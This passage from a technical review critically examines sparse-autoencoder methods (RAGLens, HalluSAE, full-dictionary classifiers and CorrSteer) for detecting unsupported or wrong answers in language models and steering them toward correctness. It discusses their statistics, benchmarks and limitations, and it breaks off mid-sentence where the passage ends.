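Single features gave weak warnings of errors, so an obvious next step is to combine many of them. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGLens, a detector that combines 1,000 features. It applies to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system retrieves documents relevant to a question and puts them in the prompt for the model to answer from. Models sometimes add statements that the documents do not support, and RAGLens estimates whether an answer contains one.

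A statement is unsupported if the source documents do not back it up, whether or not it is true. If the documents about a restaurant never mention outdoor seating and the model says the restaurant has some, the answer is unsupported even if the restaurant has a terrace. If a document gives the wrong opening hours and the model repeats them, the answer is supported but wrong. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later detector for the same task, warns that such methods may flag useful information just because it is not in the documents, and that their output does not guarantee that an answer is correct.

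### From tokens to a score

RAGLens checks an answer after a model has written it. The model processes the question, the documents and the answer together, and an SAE on one layer encodes the activations at each of the answer's $T$ tokens. These activations contain information that earlier layers copied from the documents, so the detector doesn't need to examine the document tokens. For Llama 2 7B, the SAE has 131,072 features.

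For each feature, Xiong and colleagues take the largest activation in the answer. They sort these maxima into 50 bins, with thresholds set at quantiles, and estimate the mutual information between the bin and the label. Unlike on/off coding, this many bins lets the score reflect how strongly a feature is active. They keep the $K' = 1{,}000$ features with the highest scores, which is less than 1 per cent of the dictionary. Because they score each feature separately, they can keep two near-copies of the same feature even though the second adds almost no information.

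The classifier is a generalised additive model (GAM), which is a sum of one learned curve per feature. If $P$ is the estimated probability that the answer contains an unsupported statement and $\bar z_j$ is the maximum activation of feature $j$, then

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{K'} f_j(\bar z_j).$$

In logistic regression, every $f_j$ would be a straight line. A GAM can learn a curve that stays flat at low activations, rises steeply and then levels off, but it cannot learn that one feature matters only when another is active. This limitation seems to matter little here, since the GAM outperformed logistic regression and two classifiers that can learn such combinations. On the summaries in RAGTruth, a benchmark of nearly 18,000 model answers with human annotations, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.766 and the GAM had 0.819.

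### One activation in a hundred tokens

An unsupported statement may occupy only a few tokens of a long answer, so a feature that responds to it will be inactive on almost all the others. Xiong and colleagues justify taking a feature's maximum activation across tokens with a theorem about such rare features. They assume that a feature activates independently at each token, with a small probability $p_1$ in unsupported answers and $p_0$ in supported ones, and that its strength when active has the same distribution in both classes.

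The probability that the feature is inactive at all $T$ tokens is $(1-p)^T$, so the probability that it is active at least once is

$$q = 1-(1-p)^T.$$

While $Tp$ is small, $q$ is close to $Tp$, and a tiny difference between $p_1$ and $p_0$ becomes about $T$ times larger. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are unsupported, $\bar p$ the average of the two probabilities and $\Delta p$ their difference. The theorem states that if $T\bar p$ is much less than 1, the mutual information between the maximum $\bar z$ and the label $\ell$ is

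$$I(\bar z;\ell) = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{2\ln 2}\cdot\frac{T(\Delta p)^2}{\bar p} + O\big((T\bar p)^2\big).$$

Suppose there are equal numbers of supported and unsupported answers, and a feature is active at 0.3 per cent of tokens in unsupported answers and 0.1 per cent in supported ones. The difference is 0.2 percentage points at any single token. Over 100 tokens, the feature is active at least once in 26.0 per cent of unsupported answers and 9.5 per cent of supported ones, a difference of 16.5 points. Knowing whether it was ever active provides 0.034 bits of information about the label, about 90 times as much as one token provides. The theorem's formula gives 0.036 bits.

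In a small dataset, noise can mask even 0.034 bits of mutual information. With 50 bins and 500 answers, a useless feature whose values fill every bin will have an estimated mutual information of about 0.07 bits on average, by chance. A rare feature is zero in most answers and fills only a few bins, so its estimate is inflated less. The ranking can therefore favour features that are often active over rare ones that are more informative. This inflation shrinks as the dataset grows, and with 5,000 answers the chance value is only about 0.007 bits.

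The theorem gives a good reason to use activations from the whole answer rather than a single token, and the experimental results support this. With Llama 2 7B, replacing each feature's maximum activation across the answer with its activation at the last token lowered the AUROC from 0.884 to 0.810 on RAGTruth's question answering, from 0.819 to 0.751 on summaries, and from 0.845 to 0.830 on descriptions written from structured data.

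But it is not a reason to prefer the maximum to the mean. If a feature is active at only one token, its mean is that activation divided by $T$, so for answers of equal length the mean carries the same information as the maximum. The error term also holds only if $p_1$ and $p_0$ are fairly close. For a feature that is never active in supported answers, which is the most useful kind, the formula gives a value about 28 per cent too low when the labels are balanced, no matter how small $T\bar p$ is.

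A more serious limitation is that sparse activations weren't the best input. Xiong and colleagues also tried the encoder's raw outputs, before the function that sets most of them to zero. For Llama 3.2 1B on RAGTruth, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 0.781 with the raw outputs and 0.761 with the sparse activations. The difference was much larger on TofuEval, a set of meeting summaries (0.687 against 0.564). The raw outputs are rarely zero, so the theorem does not apply to them.

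### Clustered tokens and long answers

The assumption that tokens are independent is doubtful because unsupported statements span several tokens. Furumai and colleagues note that human annotators mark contiguous spans, and they improved token-level detection by assuming that neighbouring tokens usually share a label. A feature that responds to an invented date is likely to be active on several consecutive tokens of the date. If the activations in the example came in runs of ten, 100 tokens would give the feature only about ten independent chances to activate. It would then be active in about 3 per cent of unsupported answers and 1 per cent of supported ones, and the information would fall to about a tenth of its earlier value.

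A constant $p_1$ is also unrealistic. A long answer may contain one invented number and otherwise follow the documents closely. Adding more supported text to such an answer gives the feature more chances to activate for other reasons, but no more chances to activate because of the error.

Even under the theorem's assumptions, greater length helps only up to a point. In the example, the gap between the two classes is widest at about 550 tokens, where the feature is active in 81 per cent of unsupported answers and 42 per cent of supported ones. At 3,000 tokens, it is active in almost all unsupported answers and 95 per cent of supported ones, so any remaining information would have to come mainly from the size of the feature's maximum activation.

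The maximum also tends to rise with answer length, which is a problem because unsupported answers are likely to be longer. Longer answers have more room for an unsupported statement. If unsupported answers have 150 tokens and supported ones have 100, a feature that is active at 0.2 per cent of tokens in both will be active at least once in 26 per cent of unsupported answers and 18 per cent of supported ones. Comparing RAGLens with a classifier that uses only the number of tokens would show how much of its performance depends on length, but the baselines do not include one.

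### Detection scores

The main tests used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on two human-annotated datasets, RAGTruth and Dolly. For each model, the detector judged answers that the model itself had written. Xiong and colleagues compared the detector with 20 other methods, including asking a model to judge the answer, measuring the model's uncertainty and training classifiers on its activations.

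| Dataset and model | AUROC of RAGLens | Best AUROC among the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, 7B | 0.841 | 0.746 |
| Dolly, 7B | 0.876 | 0.795 |
| RAGTruth, 13B | 0.896 | 0.850 |
| Dolly, 13B | 0.857 | 0.842 |

RAGLens came first in all four comparisons, though by only 0.015 in the last. Four of the uncertainty methods each have the same score for the 7B and 13B models to four decimal places, which is implausible for methods that depend on each model's own outputs, so the baseline figures need some caution. None of the four is the strongest baseline, so the margins in the table do not depend on their scores.

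Furumai and colleagues provide a better check. They ran RAGLens as a baseline for their own detector, along with SAPLMA, a dense probe that RAGLens had beaten by 0.13 in the original comparison on RAGTruth with Llama 2 7B. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets, RAGLens beat SAPLMA in five of six comparisons of whole answers, but its average lead was only 0.024. In locating unsupported tokens, it was slightly ahead on RAGTruth and behind on HalluRAG, a dataset labeled by GPT-4o, with all three models. RAGLens therefore appears to be a good detector, but its advantage over a dense probe is probably much smaller than the original comparison suggests.

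Xiong and colleagues also used the detector to correct answers. They told Llama 2 7B that its answer contained unsupported content and asked for a revision. In one condition, they also listed the suspect phrases. Human annotators found unsupported content in 32 of 45 original answers, 28 revisions after the general warning and 25 after the warning that listed phrases. A control with randomly chosen phrases would show whether the features had located the errors or whether any specific request for changes would have helped. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, recommends evaluating detection separately from improvements to the text for much the same reason.

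### Transfer to other datasets and tasks

To test transfer, Xiong and colleagues trained a detector on one dataset and applied it to the others. RAGTruth combines question answering, summaries and descriptions of businesses. AggreFact and TofuEval contain only summaries. These are the AUROCs with Llama 2 7B:

| Trained on | RAGTruth | AggreFact | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.881 | 0.802 | 0.764 |
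| AggreFact | 0.533 | 0.833 | 0.612 |
| TofuEval | 0.775 | 0.616 | 0.785 |

The detector trained on RAGTruth scores only 0.02 to 0.03 lower than detectors trained on the target dataset. The one trained on AggreFact performs close to chance on RAGTruth, and slightly below chance (0.467) with Llama 2 13B. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to RAGTruth's variety of tasks. That is plausible, but RAGTruth may also have helped by providing more training answers. It also includes summaries, so the other two datasets were not entirely new to the detector.

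Training a detector on one RAGTruth task and applying it to another is a stricter test. With the 7B model, a detector trained on summaries had an AUROC of 0.825 on question answering, compared with 0.884 for a detector trained on question answering itself. A detector trained on the business descriptions had an AUROC of 0.662 on question answering and 0.539 on summaries. Xiong and colleagues note that transferred detectors usually beat the same model when it reasons step by step about whether the answer is supported. But those judgments had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.57, so a detector only had to do slightly better than chance to beat them.

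### The same mistake with different documents

A test with edited documents shows the difference between an unsupported statement and a wrong one. Xiong and colleagues studied a feature of Llama 3.1 8B that responds to precise numbers missing from the documents. In one example, a model had written that the soft-ball stage of candy-making occurs at 245–250°F, although a retrieved passage put it at 235–240°F. The feature was strongly active on the incorrect range. Its activation dropped when the researchers edited the passages to include that range, and also when they removed the passages. The statement was equally wrong in all three cases, so this feature would be a poor detector of factual errors. The examples were hand-picked, but they are good evidence that at least one selected feature compares the answer with the documents.

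RAGLens's AUROC of 0.841 isn't directly comparable to the 0.732 that Ferrando and colleagues obtained for factual questions or the 0.6 that Tahimic and Cheng obtained for code. A model can recognize an unsupported statement just by comparing two pieces of text in its input, but to recognize a wrong answer about a basketball player's birthplace, it needs some indication that its own knowledge is missing or unreliable. RAGLens also reads features from the finished answer, while both earlier studies read them before the answer began. Any of these differences could explain its higher score, rather than its use of 1,000 features instead of one.

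The detector does not need access to the model that wrote the answer. In the transfer tests, it used features from Llama 2 7B to check answers by many models, including commercial ones, and scored 0.881 on RAGTruth. Those features could not have captured the internal states of the models that wrote the answers. The score may be somewhat inflated, because models and tasks differ in how often they produce unsupported statements, and a detector can score higher by recognizing the model or the task.

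Another feature of Llama 3.1 8B is active just before unsupported ages and dates, but suppressing it did not make the model more faithful. Given the text "at the age of" and a document that stated no age, the model wrote 25 with the feature set to zero and 30 with it set to −20. With the feature raised to 20, the model wrote "an unspecified age". Xiong and colleagues suggest that the feature represents the possibility that a detail is unsupported. They report only a few such examples, but amplifying a feature that predicts errors may reduce them.

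### Choosing layers by an energy difference

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested *HalluSAE*, another SAE-based detector of "hallucinations", but they use the word to mean wrong factual answers. They ran it on Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope autoencoders of 131,072 features per layer. GPT-4o and then human reviewers labelled each short answer by comparing it with a reference answer and background information, so the labels are much closer to the correctness labels of Ferrando and colleagues than to those of RAGLens.

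RAGLens uses a layer fixed in advance, whereas HalluSAE first searches for a suitable range. Chen and colleagues average the feature vectors of the factual answers in each layer and define an answer's "geometric potential energy" as its squared distance from that average:

$$E_l = \lVert f_l - \mu_l \rVert_2^2.$$

Here $f_l$ is the answer's feature vector in layer $l$ and $\mu_l$ is the average for factual answers. The difference $\Delta E_l$ is the mean energy of wrong answers minus that of factual answers. The chosen range starts at the first layer where this difference grows for three layers in a row and ends where it reaches its maximum. This gives layers 23 to 35 of 42, over which the difference grows from 5,862 to 121,245.

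Chen and colleagues interpret this 20.7-fold increase as a phase transition, an abrupt change in the model's internal state that leads to an error. A simpler explanation is that activations tend to grow in later layers. Activations 4.5 times as large would increase squared distances by about the same factor without separating wrong answers from right ones any better. Dividing the difference by the energy of factual answers in the same layer would test this. The energy plot also includes all 900 answers of each class, so the test answers appear to have influenced the choice of layers.

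### Attributing errors to features

To choose features within those layers, Chen and colleagues estimate how much each one favours the wrong answer over the right one. For a feature with activation $s_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, the score is

$$C_i = s_i\, d_i^{\top}(u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{correct}}),$$

where $u_{\text{wrong}}$ and $u_{\text{correct}}$ are the vectors the model uses to turn its final residual stream into scores for the two answer tokens. Suppose one unit of a feature adds 0.2 to the score of the wrong year and subtracts 0.1 from that of the right year. With an activation of 8, its contribution to the error is $8 \times 0.3 = 2.4$. Chen and colleagues average the size of these contributions over the training answers, keep the top 100 features and train a logistic regression on their activations.

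Unlike mutual information, this method requires the researcher to know both the wrong token and the right one for every training question. It also tends to select features that promote particular answers. For example, one feature in layer 27 pushes the model towards "1993", which predicts an error if the right year is 1989 but would help if it is 1993.

Chen and colleagues call the selected features causal, but the score measures only a feature's direct effect on the output. A feature in layer 23 also affects the output through the 18 layers that follow, and the study includes no interventions to measure its total effect.

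### From HaluEval to TriviaQA

Chen and colleagues trained their detector, HalluSAE, on the hallucination benchmark HaluEval and report an AUROC of 0.929 on held-out answers. To test it on another domain, they applied it without retraining to 4,000 answers to questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz dataset, where its AUROC was 0.804. HaloScope, the best competing method, uses the model's full activations and had an AUROC of 0.844 on HaluEval and 0.789 on TriviaQA. HalluSAE's lead therefore shrank from 0.085 on HaluEval to 0.015 on TriviaQA. The change of domain was modest, because both datasets consist of factual questions with short answers.

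Most of the method's extra steps add little on TriviaQA. Using all 42 layers, with 420 features, gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the 13 selected layers. Scoring features only by how much they promote the wrong answer also gave 0.79, so the energy difference adds almost nothing to transfer. Random features did clearly worse, so the attribution step finds useful features.

Several figures in the paper also conflict. The main text describes training on 80 per cent of HaluEval and testing on the rest, while the appendix gives a 70/15/15 split in one place and a test set of 360 answers, or 20 per cent, in another. The AUROC on TriviaQA is 0.804 in the main results and 0.840 in the appendix, and random features score 0.68 on it in one comparison and 0.62 in another. The paper reports the detector's accuracy on HaluEval as both 82.8 and 85.6 per cent. With either set of figures, the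 detector does substantially worse on new questions but still scores well above chance. However, the discrepancies are larger than its lead over HaloScope on TriviaQA, so that lead is too uncertain to count as evidence that sparse features transfer better than full activations.

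## How many features to keep when predicting a model's correctness

RAGLens uses 1,000 features and HalluSAE uses 100, but a classifier can also use every feature in the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared short lists of features with the full set for detecting toxic (insulting or abusive) text. They then used the full set to predict whether a model answers questions correctly. Their language models were the Gemma 2 base models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned 9B.

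### Three inputs to one classifier

The classifier is always a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a learned weight and adds up the results. Only the inputs differ. Two of them start from the sum of each feature's activations over all $T$ tokens of a text:

$$F_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{t,i}.$$

The full on/off set replaces every sum with 1 if it exceeds 1 and with 0 otherwise. This gives the classifier 16,384 zeros and ones per text, or 131,072 with the wider autoencoders for the 9B models.

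The short list contains only the $n$ features whose average sums differ most between the two classes, with $n$ set to 10, 20 or 50. If $\bar F_i^{+}$ and $\bar F_i^{-}$ are the averages on toxic and harmless training texts, a feature's score is

$$d_i = \left|\bar F_i^{+} - \bar F_i^{-}\right|.$$

The third input is the hidden state, the model's ordinary activation vector, at the last token of the text.

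Unlike the t-statistic, $d_i$ does not adjust for how much a feature varies within each class, so it favours features with large activations. Suppose one feature averages 50 on toxic texts and 40 on harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 40 in each class, while another averages 2 and 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The first has the higher score, 10 against 2, but the second separates the classes far better. Sums also grow with text length, so differences in length can distort them even more easily than they distort the maximum.

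The comparison with hidden states is a little unfair, because the sums cover the whole text and the hidden state covers only one token. RAGLens, for example, did worse when Xiong and colleagues used its features from the last token only. Any lead of the on/off set over hidden states could come from pooling across tokens, so hidden states averaged over all tokens would have been a better baseline.

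### Where the short list loses

Most of the scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The toxicity data came from TextDetox, a shared research task whose organisers compiled 2,500 toxic and 2,500 harmless texts in each language. With balanced classes, a constant guess has a macro F1 of 0.33 and a coin flip about 0.50. These are the results for texts in their original languages:

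| Model and layer | Short list | Full on/off set | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, layer 9 | 0.724 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 0.764 | 0.794 | 0.792 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 0.785 | 0.766 | 0.765 |
| 9B instruction-tuned, layer 9 | 0.722 | 0.754 | 0.755 |
| 9B instruction-tuned, layer 20 | 0.735 | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| 9B instruction-tuned, layer 31 | 0.767 | 0.751 | 0.755 |

The short list scores 0.03 to 0.05 below the full set at layers 9 and 20, and about 0.02 above it at layer 31. Over the six rows, the short list averages 0.750, while the full set and the hidden states both average 0.768. Gallifant and colleagues write that short lists consistently lag behind the full set, but also that short lists have the higher average, which is inconsistent with the averages here.

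A researcher who can choose the layer would compare the best short list with the best full set. The short list scores 0.009 lower in the base model and 0.017 lower in the instruction-tuned one, which seems a small loss in exchange for a classifier that a person can read.

The preprint by Gallifant and colleagues doesn't show how few features are enough. Its scores for 10, 20 and 50 features are identical to three decimals in every row, so the table above combines them in one column. Adding 40 features to a classifier would normally change at least the third decimal, so a mistake in the code or the preprint's table is more likely than the extra features having no effect. The scores could belong to any of the three feature counts.

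### Training data, width and pooling

Gallifant and colleagues also trained on samples of the toxicity data, ranging from 5 to 100 per cent of it. They report F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 for the full feature set, 0.80 to 0.85 for hidden states and 0.75 to 0.80 for short lists of features. The short lists did not win even on small samples, where having only a few weights to estimate might have helped. The full feature set leads hidden states by about 0.05 here but ties with them in the results by layer, so its lead evidently depends on which languages, layers and settings are averaged.

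Classifiers using the full set of features did worse with wider autoencoders, and the drop was steepest when they received the sums instead of zeros and ones. Gallifant and colleagues note that Kantamneni and colleagues had found the opposite for features chosen by mean difference. The number of weights may explain both results. When the width goes from 16,384 to 131,072, a classifier on the full set has to estimate eight times as many weights, and many of the new features will fit the training texts by chance. A classifier on 20 features has 20 weights at any width, so it benefits from the larger choice of features without having more weights to estimate.

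The study also used a second kind of "top" selection, which is easy to confuse with the short list. The researchers kept only the 20 or 50 strongest activations at each token before adding them up. The features kept differ from token to token, so the classifier still receives the whole dictionary. The autoencoders have roughly 100 active features per token, so keeping 20 discards about four fifths of them. Keeping 50 worked better than keeping 20, and sometimes slightly better than the full on/off set, as long as the researchers left the sums unchanged.

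These pooling tests covered a wider range of tasks, including detecting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and sorting bank customers' queries. Middle layers did slightly better than early or late ones. The 9B models averaged above 0.85, higher than the 2B model.

### What a reader can learn from the weights

A person can see everything that goes into a prediction from ten features by reading their descriptions and weights. With 16,384 features, people usually look only at those with the largest weights, but thousands of small weights may together decide the outcome.

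A short list of the features with the largest mean differences also doesn't explain the decisions of a classifier deployed with the full feature set. Gallifant and colleagues compared the top 20 features of the full classifier with the 20 largest mean differences, using layer 31 of the instruction-tuned model. As the training data grew, the overlap between the two lists disappeared. One reason may be that logistic regression weighs features jointly. If five near-copies of a feature all respond to insults, each has a large mean difference, but the regression can split one weight among them and rank all five low.

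### Predicting one model's correctness from another's features

For the correctness experiment, Gallifant and colleagues used questions from a dataset introduced in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) to study conflicts between a model's training and its prompt. Each question comes with a passage and has a named entity as its answer. In the altered versions, another entity replaces the answer in the passage, so Jane Austen might appear as the author in a text about *Frankenstein*.

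The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B wrote free-form answers, and GPT-4o-mini graded each one as correct or incorrect. The researchers then ran the prompts through all three Gemma models, using autoencoders with 16,384 features, and trained a logistic regression on each model's on/off features to predict the grade. They took the features from the prompt, as Tahimic and Cheng did for code.

With the correct passage in the prompt, macro F1 was above 0.80, but it fell by about 20 per cent when the researchers removed or altered the passage. Features from the 2B model predicted the 9B model's correctness nearly as well as the 9B model's own features, and sometimes better. Hidden states generally did worse than the on/off features. The results are in bar charts without exact values, so the size of these differences is uncertain. The charts leave out short lists of features, although the researchers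 had planned to test them, so the evidence on how many features to keep comes from toxicity and may not apply to correctness.

Gallifant and colleagues do not give the share of correct answers. This would be a serious omission with ordinary F1, but macro F1 is harder to inflate. A classifier that always guesses the same class scores 0 on the other class, so its macro F1 is half its F1 on the class it does predict and never above 0.5. Random guessing also scores no more than about 0.5 on average, whatever the share of correct answers. A macro F1 above 0.80 therefore reflects real information about which answers are correct.

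The drop with altered passages is harder to interpret without base rates. Suppose a classifier recognises 80 per cent of the correct answers and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. When half the answers are correct, its macro F1 is 0.80. When only a tenth are correct, most of the answers it marks as correct are wrong, and its macro F1 falls to 0.66 even though it still recognises 80 per cent of each kind. Misleading passages probably make correct answers rarer, so this could account for much of the drop. It is also unclear whether the grader would mark "Jane Austen" as correct in that condition because it matches the altered passage, or as wrong because she is not the author.

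### Why the smaller model does so well

Gallifant and colleagues present the result for the 2B model as promising for scalable oversight, in which a smaller and better understood model monitors a more capable one. But the 2B model has no access to the larger model's activations, so its features can only reflect the prompt and how the 2B model processes it. If these features predict as well as the 9B model's own, the simplest explanation is that both sets measure how hard the question is. The two models have similar architectures and training data, so questions that are hard for one will often be hard for the other.

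Such a predictor could still be useful, for example to send difficult questions to a person. But it would not reveal anything specific to the larger model, such as a gap in knowledge that the smaller model doesn't have. A direct test would be to compare the two models' features on questions that only one of the models gets right. If the 9B features carry information about the 9B model that the 2B features lack, they should predict the 9B model's correctness better on those questions.

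A simpler control is a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt. Gallifant and colleagues ran one on their other tasks, using TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones, but the correctness charts don't include it. If it also scored 0.80, a classifier could reach that score without using a language model.

The features' descriptions give little indication of why they predict correctness. For questions without a passage, Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions of the 2B model's top ten features include car dealerships, full stops at the ends of sentences, and phrases about a scarcity or lack of something. The last resembles the feature for missing information that Ferrando and colleagues found, and might well signal a question the model cannot answer. For questions in their original form, the 9B model's top features include cooking terms, women's health conditions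 and physical exercise. The model could do unusually well or badly on these topics, or the correlations could be due to chance.

Gallifant and colleagues see common themes across the three models, but the matches are loose. They pair a feature for economic inequality and political commentary in the 2B model with one for administrative and tax liability in the instruction-tuned 9B model. By that standard, many unrelated lists would appear to match. Reading ten features makes a predictor more transparent only if their descriptions suggest why it works, and most of these descriptions do not.

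### From English to other languages

The study's main test of generalisation was to train the toxicity classifier on English and apply it to other languages. These are the F1 scores for the full feature set of the base 9B model. The last column is the approximate number of top-20 features shared by the English classifier and a classifier trained on the other language, calculated from the published overlap scores.

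| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on English | Same, with translated texts | Shared features of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.886 | 8 |
| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | 0.771 | 7 |
| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | 0.708 | 4 |
| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | 0.593 | 2 |

Gallifant and colleagues report a loss of 15 to 20 per cent for Spanish, Russian and German, but in these figures it ranges from 9 per cent for Russian to 25 per cent for German, and is 31 per cent for Chinese. If the scores are macro F1, like most of the others in the study, the English classifier is only slightly better than a coin flip on Chinese. If they are ordinary F1, it does worse than labelling every text toxic, which would score 0.667. The instruction-tuned model scored 0.007 to 0.024 higher in all four languages.

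Transfer is better between languages that share more features, and the order of the languages is the same in both 9B models. Four languages are too few to establish a rule, but low overlap may be a sign that transfer will be poor. A researcher with a small labelled sample from a new setting could repeat the selection there and count how many of the original features reappear.

The column for translated texts is the most surprising, because translating the texts into English changes the scores by at most 0.003. Translation should remove most of the difficulty if the classifier fails because of the language. Translation may soften insults and so destroy some of the signal. Much of the loss may also come from the data. TextDetox drew on different collections for different languages, so the Russian texts differ from the English ones in where they appeared and probably in what the annotators counted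 as toxic.

A change of language is an easier test than a change of task. An insult is toxic in Spanish for much the same reason as in English, so a feature that responds to insults in both languages can keep its weight in the classifier. Correctness means different things in different tasks. A correct program passes its tests, while a correct birthplace matches a record, and a feature for obscure names may help predict whether a birthplace is correct but not whether a program is. Toxicity is also visible in the text, whereas the correctness of an answer depends on facts outside it. The toxicity features lost 0.09 to 0.26 of F1 between languages even though the label barely changed, which gives little reason to expect that features chosen on one kind of question will predict correctness on another.

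## CorrSteer: one feature per layer, then pruning

CorrSteer finds features that correlate with correctness and amplifies them to make the model answer better, whereas the classifiers in the studies above only read a model's features. Cho and colleagues first posted the method in August 2025 and presented it at ICML in 2026. They used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with an autoencoder for every layer. The method takes at most one feature from each layer, and its most elaborate version keeps a feature only if steering with it improves results on held-out questions.

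### Correlations from running sums

CorrSteer runs the model on up to 4,000 questions and scores each answer, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The autoencoders encode the activations at the generated tokens, and CorrSteer records each feature's maximum over the answer. A one-letter answer has only one token, so the maximum is the feature's value at that token.

With $z_i$ for the pooled activation of feature $i$, $y$ for the score and $n$ for the number of answers, the correlation is

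$$r_i = \frac{n\sum z_i y - \sum z_i \sum y}{\sqrt{\big(n\sum z_i^2 - (\sum z_i)^2\big)\big(n\sum y^2 - (\sum y)^2\big)}}.$$

Every term is a sum over answers, so the program can add each new answer to the sums and then discard its activations. Only $\sum z_i$, $\sum z_i^2$ and $\sum z_i y$ differ between features, so 25 layers of 16,384 features need about 1.2 million numbers, or 10 megabytes, however many answers there are. A full table of activations for 4,000 answers would have 1.6 billion entries, though most would be zero. The sums should be in double precision, because the formula subtracts large numbers that can be nearly equal.

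### Three selection rules

Let $b_l$ be the feature in layer $l$ with the highest correlation, $r(b_l)$ that correlation, and $V(F)$ the model's accuracy on validation data when the researcher steers with the set of features $F$. The three versions of CorrSteer use these sets:

$$S = \{b_{l^*}\},\quad l^* = \arg\max_l r(b_l)$$

$$A = \{b_1, b_2, \dots, b_L\}$$

$$P = \{b_l \in A : V(\{b_l\}) > V(\varnothing)\}$$

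S is the best feature in the whole model, A contains the best feature from each layer, and P contains the features in A that beat the unsteered model when used alone. In this invented example with four layers, the unsteered model gets 50 of 100 validation questions right.

| Layer | Highest correlation | Second-highest correlation | Right answers when steering with the best feature | Sets that include the best feature |
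|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 52 | A, P |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 50 | A |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 49 | S, A |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 54 | A, P |

S consists of the layer 3 feature, even though steering with it lowers accuracy, because S is chosen without the validation data. P leaves that feature out and includes the one from layer 1, which has the weakest correlation of the four. None of the sets includes the second feature in layer 3, although its correlation of 0.43 is higher than that of any feature in the other layers. Ordinary top-k selection with $k = 4$ would keep it and drop the layer 1 feature.

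Taking one feature per layer prevents near-copies within a layer from filling the set, but it also forces a choice in layers that have nothing to offer. SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, shows what can happen. Llama 3.1 8B gets almost all of them wrong, and in nine of its 31 layers the best feature has a correlation of exactly 0.377. If a feature is active on only one answer, and that answer is one of $K$ right ones among $n$, its correlation is

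$$r = \sqrt{\frac{n-K}{K(n-1)}}.$$

If 7 of 1,168 answers are right, a feature active on just one of those 7 and on no other answer has a correlation of 0.377 with correctness. The 1,168 answers are 27 per cent of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, the share that Cho and colleagues' standard split assigns to selection. So each of the nine features was probably active on a single right answer.

### How strongly to steer

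The steering strength, or coefficient, is the feature's mean activation on right answers. When scores are 0 or 1, the running sums already contain it:

$$c_i = \frac{\sum z_i y}{\sum y}.$$

At each generated token $t$, the program then adds the selected feature's decoder direction $d_{b_l}$ to the residual stream $x_{l,t}$ in each selected layer:

$$x'_{l,t} = x_{l,t} + c_{b_l}\, d_{b_l}.$$

The researcher computes the vectors in advance and keeps them fixed, so the autoencoders are not needed afterwards. Cho and colleagues report that using the vectors adds less than 0.1 per cent to the computation during generation.

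Ferrando and colleagues and Tahimic and Cheng had to tune the steering strength by hand. CorrSteer's coefficient removes that step, but it doesn't depend on the feature's activation on wrong answers. A feature that averages 40 on right answers and 38 on wrong ones gets a coefficient of 40. Steering then raises its activation to roughly 80, even though the two averages differ by only 2.

Maximum pooling causes another problem in long answers. If a feature reaches 30 at one of 200 tokens and is zero elsewhere, its maximum is 30 and its mean is 0.15. A coefficient based on the maximum would add to every token an amount that the feature normally reaches at only one. Cho and colleagues found that such large coefficients hurt performance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with multi-step solutions, so they use the mean over tokens for the coefficient there.

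### Why only positive correlations, and not the first layer

A feature that correlates negatively with correctness is more active on wrong answers, so steering with it means subtracting its direction. Because an SAE activation can't fall below zero, subtracting the direction of an inactive feature moves the residual stream to a point that doesn't match any activation the feature can have. Subtracting only as much of the direction as is present would avoid this, but would require running the autoencoder during generation. Cho and colleagues also found that steering with negatively correlated features rarely helped and sometimes did severe damage.

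There is no reason to discard negative correlations when predicting errors. On the ambiguous questions in BBQ, one of the bias benchmarks, the text does not determine the answer. For these questions, a feature in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B that responds to phrases about choices has a correlation of −0.464 with correctness. In 21 of the 25 layers, the strongest positive correlation is weaker than this, but CorrSteer never selects the feature because its correlation is negative.

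Cho and colleagues exclude the first layer because they consider most of its correlations spurious. The residual stream there mostly represents the token itself, so a feature can correlate with correctness just because a certain word is more common in right answers. Excluding the first layer leaves 25 layers in Gemma 2 2B and 31 in Llama 3.1 8B.

The exclusion removes only part of the problem. In the next layer of Gemma 2 2B, the best feature for HarmBench has a correlation of 0.692 and is automatically described as "occurrences of the semicolon character". The correct answers on HarmBench are refusals, which tend to share the same phrases. A feature read from the generated text can therefore correlate strongly with the label by responding to the wording of a refusal the model has already begun.

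### Validation on 12 prompts or 50 problems

The pruning step is a sensible safeguard because a correlated feature may not affect the answer. But it accepts even the smallest improvement, and the validation sets are sometimes tiny.

For datasets without ready-made splits, Cho and colleagues use 27 per cent of the data for selection, 3 per cent for validation and 70 per cent for testing. They report 108 selection samples for HarmBench, which implies 400 prompts in total, with 12 for validation and 280 for testing. The published scores fit this split, since Llama's unsteered refusal rate of 0.71 per cent is 2 out of 280. For GSM8K, they report reserving 50 problems for validation.

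With an accuracy $p$ of about one half, the standard error on 50 problems is

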